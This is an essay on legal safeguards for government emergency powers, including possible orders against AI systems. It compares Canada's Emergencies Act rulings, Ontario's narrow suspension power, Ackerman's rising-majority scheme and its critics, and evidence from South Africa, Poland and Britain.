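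American judges may review emergency orders against American AI systems more strictly than most uses of emergency powers. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that judges worry more about emergency powers when a president uses them at home, against people who can make the full range of constitutional arguments. They would therefore probably review an order to shut down an American chatbot more strictly than sanctions on a foreign bank.

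### Canada's inquiry and its courts

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 has most of the safeguards the American law lacks. The federal cabinet needs "reasonable grounds" to believe there is an emergency that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. A public order emergency, which covers unrest, expires after 30 days unless cabinet and Parliament extend it. Both Houses must vote on the declaration, and either can end the emergency. Afterwards the government must set up an inquiry, which must report to Parliament within 360 days after the emergency ends.

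Canada's government used the Emergencies Act for the first time on 14 February 2022. Truck drivers and others protesting against pandemic rules had occupied the centre of Ottawa, and protesters had blocked several border crossings. The emergency measures banned certain gatherings, restricted travel, froze the assets of people involved and required banks to share information about them. The House of Commons approved the emergency on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. The government ended it two days later, nine days after declaring it, while the Senate was still debating whether to approve it.

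Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, held six weeks of public hearings and questioned the prime minister. He reported in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's very high threshold, but he reached this conclusion "with reluctance" and did not find the supporting facts overwhelming.

The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, in a case brought by the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and others. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) confirmed that the decision to use the Emergencies Act was unreasonable and beyond the cabinet's legal powers. It also found the measures had infringed freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. According to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026), the court objected in particular to the rules on freezing accounts and sharing financial information.

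The inquiry and the courts disagreed mainly about one definition. Under the Emergencies Act, a public order emergency has to arise from "threats to the security of Canada", as defined in the law governing the country's intelligence service. The relevant part of the definition concerns serious violence for a political purpose. The intelligence service had advised that the protests did not meet it, but Rouleau thought that cabinet could consider other information and reach its own view. The courts held ministers more closely to the definition's wording, and economic damage from a blocked bridge is not serious violence. Rouleau also recommended removing the borrowed definition from the Act, so he may have been judging whether the government had responded sensibly to a dangerous situation, while the courts had to apply the definition as it stood.

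The inquiry and the courts also had different jobs. An inquiry can hear ministers explain themselves, criticise the police and recommend new laws, but it cannot declare a decision unlawful. A court can, if it finds the decision unreasonable under the Act, but it works mainly from the material that cabinet had at the time. The inquiry reported within a year, and Canadians learned from it how the decision was made. The courts ruled after two years and again after four, but their rulings restrict the next government.

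Neither ruling helped the people whose accounts were frozen in February 2022. If anything shortened that emergency, it was probably the votes in Parliament and the police having cleared the streets. The rulings should still make later cabinets more careful. They also help show why the words "reasonable grounds" matter. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes that judges in Britain, Canada and similar countries have usually deferred to governments on whether an emergency exists. In this case, the Canadian judges could hold ministers to a statutory test, and the last-resort clause that Alex Sobel proposed for AI in Britain also uses the words "reasonable grounds".

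### Ontario's narrow power to suspend laws

The Canadian province of Ontario has a power closer to the one that British critics wanted in 2004. Under its Emergency Management and Civil Protection Act, the provincial cabinet can suspend part of an Act during a declared emergency, but only if that part does one of three things:

- governs services, benefits or compensation, for example by setting a maximum payment or requiring a document;
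- sets a time limit for starting a court case or taking a step in one;
- charges a fee connected with the courts.

Cabinet can write a replacement rule, which applies only during the suspension. Each suspension lasts at most 90 days, though cabinet can renew it without a vote. Cabinet may not use this power to reduce a benefit, shorten a time limit or raise a fee.

The government used it in March 2020, when the pandemic closed most courtrooms. It suspended the time limits for legal proceedings from 16 March until 14 September. Someone who had until 1 April to sue over a car accident therefore had until about the end of September. Nobody lost a right to sue because of the closures, but people facing a possible claim had to wait longer to learn whether they would be sued.

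Limiting an emergency power to easing legal requirements does more to prevent abuse than limiting its duration. A minister who could only extend deadlines and waive fees could do little to harm an opponent. Such a power would not have allowed Hungary's government to end pending lawsuits, as it did by decree in February 2026.

However, Ontario's government also used a much wider power in the same Act during the pandemic, which lets it make emergency orders that normally prevail over other provincial laws. In March 2020, one order let hospitals move staff between jobs despite their union agreements. Even these orders cannot override the province's health and safety law. A Conservative MP sought similar protection for the British equivalent in 2004. Ontario's experience suggests that a legislature can safely hand over narrow powers for predictable problems, but it is weaker evidence that a government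 could do without a broad power for unpredictable ones.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a different safeguard in 2004. He wanted a law that would let governments briefly detain suspects after a terrorist attack without letting the emergency become permanent. The government could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for two or three months. After that, each two-month extension would need a larger majority, rising from 60 per cent to 70 and then to 80 for every later vote.

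Suppose a government holds 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, as many as Labour won in 2024, and declares an emergency on 1 March. In the table, all 650 members vote and the simple majority lasts for two months.

| Date of vote | Share needed | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | More than 50% | 326 | 600 | Continues to 8 May |
| 8 May | 60% | 390 | 520 | Continues to 8 July |
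| 8 July | 70% | 455 | 470 | Continues to 8 September |
| 8 September | 80% | 520 | 430 | Ends |

The government could win the votes in March and May with its own members. It would need the votes of 44 other members in July and 109 in September. The emergency would end after six months even though two thirds of the House still supported it.

Ackerman expected the later votes to influence ministers from the start, because a government that will need the opposition's support in a few months has a reason not to mistreat the opposition's voters now. He also thought the scheme would help cautious legislators, who could support the emergency twice and then refuse to support it again. Because ministers might hide embarrassing facts to win these votes, his scheme would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all the documents.

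The British Act leaves ministers free to make the same regulations again the day after losing a vote. His scheme also dealt with this problem. A new emergency declared soon after 8 September would still need 80 per cent. The requirement would fall back to 70 per cent after two months, and so on down to a simple majority. The high threshold could cause trouble if an unrelated attack happened in October, though most legislators would probably vote for emergency powers in the days after a real attack.

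### Can law bind a government in a crisis?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, doubt that any scheme of this kind would work. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), they compared the responses to the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases officials acted first, often under old laws written for other purposes. The government rescued the insurer AIG, for example, by stretching a 1932 lending law. Congress then gave officials large new powers, and the courts mostly did not intervene until the danger had faded.

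Posner and Vermeule think this pattern is almost inevitable. Before a crisis, legislators have little reason to spend time on rules for it. Once it begins, they are too slow and know too little to manage it. After a scandal they may pass a law to restrain the president, as they did in 1976, but the anger fades and later members do not enforce the law. Posner and Vermeule argue that politics still restrains a president, and does so more than law. After September 11, George W. Bush's administration claimed constitutional powers of its own and used them to defy Acts of Congress. In 2008, when it had lost popularity and credibility, it dropped such claims and deferred to Congress.

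Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. If politicians exploit panic and presidents guard their powers, it is hard to see why they would pass a law that takes those powers away. Ackerman's answer was that Congress had repealed the old laws on detention, so if the Supreme Court rejected President Bush's claim to detain Americans on his own authority, Bush would have to bargain with Congress. But later in 2004 the Court found that Congress had already authorised the detention of enemy fighters in its 2001 resolution on the use of force. Bush therefore had no need to bargain, and Congress never passed Ackerman's law.

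### Would the scheme make emergencies normal?

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, worry that the scheme would be used too often. They argue that once the law has a special category for emergencies, politicians will find it hard not to use it. If an attack on a shopping mall killed a dozen people, in their example, few legislators would want to tell the victims' families that it was not serious enough to count. Justice Robert Jackson of the Supreme Court raised a similar concern in 1952, writing that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, applies that line to President Trump.

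Tribe and Gudridge add that six months is a long time. If serious attacks came every five years, as Ackerman feared, the country would be under emergency rule about a tenth of the time. They also doubt that repeated votes would make legislators more careful. Research on group decisions suggests that people often hide their doubts when most of the group seems to agree, and that groups can become more extreme as they keep deliberating. Ackerman replied that this research applies better to juries than to legislatures.

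Some critics of emergency laws would rather keep ordinary constitutional law in force and let judges apply it to the crisis. Much of what prevents attacks, they say, is dull, permanent work such as translating and sharing intelligence, for which an emergency law is "short when it needs to be long". This is a good argument about preparation, and it applies equally to the customer lists and shutdown drills that a government would need before an AI emergency. It is less convincing about the days after a disaster, when ministers will take special powers under some law, whether or not that law strictly limits them.

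### Evidence that could settle the argument

The most useful evidence would come from countries that require larger majorities to keep extending an emergency, but Ackerman found only one, South Africa. Its constitution lets a simple majority of the National Assembly approve a state of emergency for 21 days and then extend it for up to three months. Every later extension needs 60 per cent of all members. Ackerman admired the rule but noted that the governing party then held almost two thirds of the seats, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely.

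The pandemic did not test South Africa's strictest safeguards, because the government used a different law. In March 2020 a minister declared a "state of disaster" under the Disaster Management Act, which lets the minister extend it month by month without a vote in Parliament. The state of disaster lasted more than two years. British ministers similarly relied on other laws that month instead of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Both governments obeyed the law and still avoided the strictest safeguards, which suggests that a scheme like Ackerman's would work only if no law with weaker safeguards were available.

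Poland allows a state of emergency to last up to 90 days and to be extended only once, by up to 60 days. In September 2021 the government declared one along the border with Belarus, and later extended it. When the government could not extend it again, Parliament passed an ordinary law that let it keep people out of the border area. The limit forced the government to seek new legislation from Parliament, but it did not end the restrictions.

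Votes on renewal partly test whether support grows or shrinks. The House of Commons voted to keep the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Support fell slightly, from 93 per cent of the votes cast to 86 per cent, as Ackerman predicted, and there is no sign that doubters came round to the powers. But both votes would have passed his 80 per cent test, the second of them a year into the pandemic. If the test counted all 650 members, as South Africa's does with its own, the first vote would have failed even at 60 per cent, though more members would surely have turned up if it had mattered. Requiring a larger majority at each renewal may therefore do little to shorten an emergency that most parties believe in, and much more to stop a government from continuing one alone.

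The Canadian and American rulings show that governments obey courts and sometimes lose. But Posner and Vermeule could accept both rulings, because the Canadian one came long after the protests had ended and the American one concerned a trade deficit, which is not a sudden crisis. A better test of their view would be a government that lost a vote or a court case while most people still thought the danger was real. If it gave up the power, they would be wrong that the law can do little. Posner and Vermeule would be largely right if governments repeatedly ignored such defeats or found another law to rely on within days.

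To test the worry that emergencies will become normal, researchers would instead have to compare a country before and after it adopted a scheme like Ackerman's. They would count how often it declared emergencies, how long they lasted, and how many people the events behind them harmed. If governments began to declare emergencies over smaller and smaller events, Tribe and Gudridge would have the better argument. The American figures fit their prediction, but the US president can renew an emergency alone, which Ackerman wanted to prevent.
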